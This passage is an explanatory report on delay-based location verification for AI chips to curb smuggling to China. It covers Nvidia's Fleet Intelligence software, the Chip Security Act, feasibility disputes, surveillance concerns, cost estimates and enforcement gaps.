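In their location tests, the timed replies came from the host computer's network connection, and the GPU's fingerprint was a separate measurement. They combined the two in a tamper-evident record, which shows that nobody has changed the measurements since but doesn't by itself prove that the fingerprinted GPU was where the replies came from.

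### Whom the scheme would deter

CNAS describes three classes of adversary, and Brass and Aarne use them to judge how well location verification would work.

| Class | Behaviour | Example | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on evasion and strongly wants to avoid discovery | US technology company | Deterred |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery | International shell company | Probably deterred |
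| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and doesn't mind discovery | Rogue state | Higher costs and occasional detection |

The prediction for covert adversaries matters most for smuggling. Brass and Aarne argue that a company hiding smuggled chips would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time, and that one mistake could lead to an investigation. This argument is less convincing if many honest chips also fail the test, because the company could let its own chips fail without standing out. Deterrence therefore depends on having enough landmarks for most honest chips to pass, and on someone investigating the failures.

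Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, much as international nuclear inspections aim to reveal cheating rather than make it impossible. CNAS also says tamper-evident chips may be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine them. Signs that a chip's key had been extracted could then expose its owner, even if the measured delays looked perfect.

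Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification as highly effective and not invasive, and recommend it as a continuous first check, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Inspections also have weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and used non-working replicas with copied serial-number labels to deceive inspectors. Such replicas could not have signed a landmark's challenge without a working chip.

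## What has been built, what the law may require and what it would achieve

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, has few ways of finding out where an AI chip goes once it has left the United States. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), CSET analyst Jacob Feldgoise described a typical case in which a server company sells to someone it believes is a legitimate buyer, and the server ends up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

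Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia. Smugglers relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought about 100,000 GPUs into China in one year, though the estimate's range is very wide.

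Nvidia and the server builders have limited legal reason to track their chips after selling them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these companies are not responsible for what happens once a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them. They must not deliberately avoid finding out, but they don't have to trace every later sale.

BIS can send inspectors, but the Super Micro case suggests how a smuggler might deceive them. Epoch AI reports that US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. The indictment alleges that replica servers were used and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials, confirm that the equipment works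 and, for stronger proof, have a powered-on chip attest to its identity.

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a CNAS working paper, Fist and Grunewald proposed asking owners to return randomly chosen chips for inspection, so that inspectors would not have to travel to them. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Unlike a timing check, this would work for chips that are switched off. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* discusses mechanisms on the chip itself, including location verification and "operating licences", without which a chip would stop working or lose some of its functions.

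### The prototype and Nvidia's software

Developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's Cloud Run service, so an operator might be able to rent landmarks instead of building them. The demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can sign a challenge while a landmark times the reply. It is weaker evidence that the method would be accurate on a worldwide network or would withstand owners who try to defeat it.

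In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional software product for monitoring the performance, temperature and power use of GPUs in data centres. Nvidia presented the software as a way to keep machines running efficiently. Reuters reported that the company had also built and privately demonstrated a feature that could determine which country a chip was in.

Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech* reports that the feature uses the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers and the chips' "confidential computing" functions, which protect data during processing and support attestation. TechInformed adds that customers install the program themselves and that its location estimates are similar to those of other Internet-based services. If the program looks for the most likely location, as those services do, an owner could shift the estimate by adding delay, but added delay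 would not defeat the exclusion test.

Nvidia is making the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for some cloud providers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

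Nvidia also promised to keep checking at customers' sites that products had stayed where they were permitted to be (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no total from which to calculate the share of its chips being monitored (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

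The requirement applies to known cloud companies, but a smuggler may divert chips before they reach one. Those chips would never run the software, and Nvidia could notice they were missing only if it knew which chips each customer should have installed.

Older chips are another gap. Voltgrid News relays a report that Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and on the newer Vera Rubin. Without attestation, another machine could reply in the chip's place. The gap matters because vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold smuggled H100s, which are Hopper chips. The H100 prototype suggests that Hopper chips could support attestation too, and *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* quotes an Nvidia official as saying in 2025 that the company was examining options for them.

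Voltgrid News also cites a CSET estimate that ping-based verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At the fibre limit, the RTT over that distance is about 0.32 ms, less than half the shortest delay that Alpay and Alpay measured for their B200. An error of 32 km is small enough to identify the country in most places, but too large to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

### The Chip Security Act

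Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version required high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The deadline was 180 days after the bill became law.

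The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern". The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

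It also applies to chips that are re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. This wording would seem to exempt a chip already installed abroad as long as it stayed with the same owner in the same place. The many GPUs exported before the deadline could therefore remain unchecked for years.

A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the text expressly includes periodic on-site audits or inventories. Timing is therefore one of several permitted methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals.

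Accounts differ over who would choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal background, reads the March text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes companies choosing their own method, with the department able to require additional ones. The choice of method would matter a lot in practice, because an annual inventory might satisfy the law while giving a smuggler months to move the chips.

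Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro allegations make this a serious concern.

The bill cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a geofence would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). This clause prevents the government from using the law to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one, and Congress could still require one later. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act* but overstates it, claiming that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms.

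Congressional leaders then moved to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December 2026.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The package would also include a bill restricting chip sales to China and another restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released nor passed the final text, which could differ from the March version. Faisal describes the chip-security measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it apparently still permits methods other than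 timing. If the measure became law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

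Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

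Foster's recollection alone would be modest evidence, since he has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's conduct gives it more weight. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company required a whole class of customers to use its own location-checking software. Such software already monitors 100,000 GPUs, so it is hard to argue that it is infeasible.

Still, the association could be right about a more demanding standard. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that cooperative customers can install software that reports a location, but the March text calls for reliable verification of illegal diversion, which would have to work even when owners don't want their chips found. The product is much weaker evidence that this can be done, especially on chips for which it does not support attestation.

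Timing is also in dispute. Transformer reports that critics considered the original 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary encryption key. IAPS estimated that implementation could take as little as six months. The two-to-three-year estimate applies only if verification needs new hardware. The one-year deadline in the March text leaves more room for a firmware update, but a redesign to protect keys from an owner with physical access would take longer.

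### Surveillance and back doors

China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged security problems with its H20 chip, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or back doors. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China also denounced the plan to add the three export-control measures to the defence bill.

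A timing check needs only the chip's signature and the time its reply took. It doesn't need access to the user's data or models, or any ability to control the chip. IAPS argued in 2024 that the method would let owners support their own claims about where their chips are, and would not allow invasive, one-sided monitoring. The Decoder reports that software experts think a chip's location can be verified without weakening its security.

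Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, collects much more. Nvidia's May 2026 description lists how heavily each chip is used, its memory traffic, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. Operators want this information for maintenance, but it could also reveal how busy a data centre is. The argument that location checks are harmless therefore holds for the minimal version, and a foreign customer might reasonably want to know which version a regulator or supplier intends to use.

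Foreign customers might also worry that location checks will lead to further controls. In the same report that described the check as non-invasive, IAPS suggested that regulators could eventually shut down or slow down chips whose location they cannot verify. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. Neither proposal is part of the Chip Security Act or shows that current chips have a back door, but both make it harder to persuade buyers that verification will never lead to remote control.

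The commercial risk is that customers turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer reports this concern but notes that Huawei's chips were still far behind American ones in quality and quantity. No one knows how many buyers would accept worse chips to avoid a location check. Smugglers' continued demand for Nvidia chips suggests that some buyers care a great deal about the difference in performance.

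### What it would cost

Published cost estimates differ mainly because they cover different things and assume different numbers of landmarks.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Number of landmarks | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS (2024) | Setting up the system and running it for several years | A few dozen at most | Under $1 million in total |
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | Landmarks only | 100–500 | About $25,000 each per year |
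| Avellar and Grunewald (2026) | Firmware development | Not applicable | Under $1 million |
| Avellar and Grunewald (2026) | Landmarks only | Not stated | $2.5–12.5 million per year |

In its 2024 report, IAPS very tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, consistent with the report's total of under $1 million.

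Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 report for both of their figures, but its assumptions do not lead to $2.5–12.5 million a year. Even 500 servers at $6,500 each would cost only $3.25 million. That range matches the IAPS estimate that Transformer reported, since 100 servers at $25,000 each cost $2.5 million and 500 cost $12.5 million. The IAPS estimate is probably the source of the landmark figure. The 2024 report also gave "under $1 million" as the cost of the whole system, while Avellar and Grunewald give it as the cost of the firmware alone.

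The larger estimate is safer for planning, because most honest owners will pass the exclusion test only if there are landmarks close to their chips. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the trade that would be monitored. It comes to $125 a year for each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, and is 0.5% of the value of the chips in the Super Micro case.

None of these figures includes inspections or investigations of chips that fail the check. That work could cost more than the servers if false alarms are common. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise and two colleagues, describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

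### What it would add to enforcement

Like Avellar and Grunewald, CSET prefers ping-based checks backed by inspections, but it is less confident in the checks. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings limit their net value and have received too little attention.

CSET's caution seems justified, particularly because chips cannot respond to a landmark while in transit or storage. According to Transformer, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. If a chip were diverted at that stage and never connected to a landmark, the only sign would be its failure to report, which someone would notice only if they knew it should have reported by then.

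CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several sales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry to support random return requests, but they acknowledge that foreign governments and re-exporters may not cooperate. Without such records, a missing chip would be hard to distinguish from one still in a warehouse.

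Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, while CSET considers ping-based checks more robust than having owners mail in their chips. Return requests can check a chip that is offline, but they test only a sample and someone has to handle the hardware. Replacing a few chips should not be a great burden in itself. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults.

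They also disagree about who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chip manufacturers, which already control the firmware and keys. CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia currently has such a conflict, because it operates the servers that might reveal diversion by its own customers. A third party would still depend on the manufacturer to say which keys belong to which chips.

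CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate any of them. This fits the flexible wording of the March bill. It would also supply the evidence that is most lacking, if companies report how often chips in their proper location fail the check and how many leads turn out to be diversion. A trial with only cooperative customers could measure false alarms but would reveal little about smugglers.

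Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the location check in either case. BIS issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026, and one of the other bills proposed for the defence package also addresses it.

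Those BIS rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which gives honest companies a reason to want verification. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements, though he did not yet know whether this would slow business. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. IAPS suggested in 2024 that location checks could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. So far, Nvidia has announced an obligation for its customers, but BIS has not promised easier licences in return.
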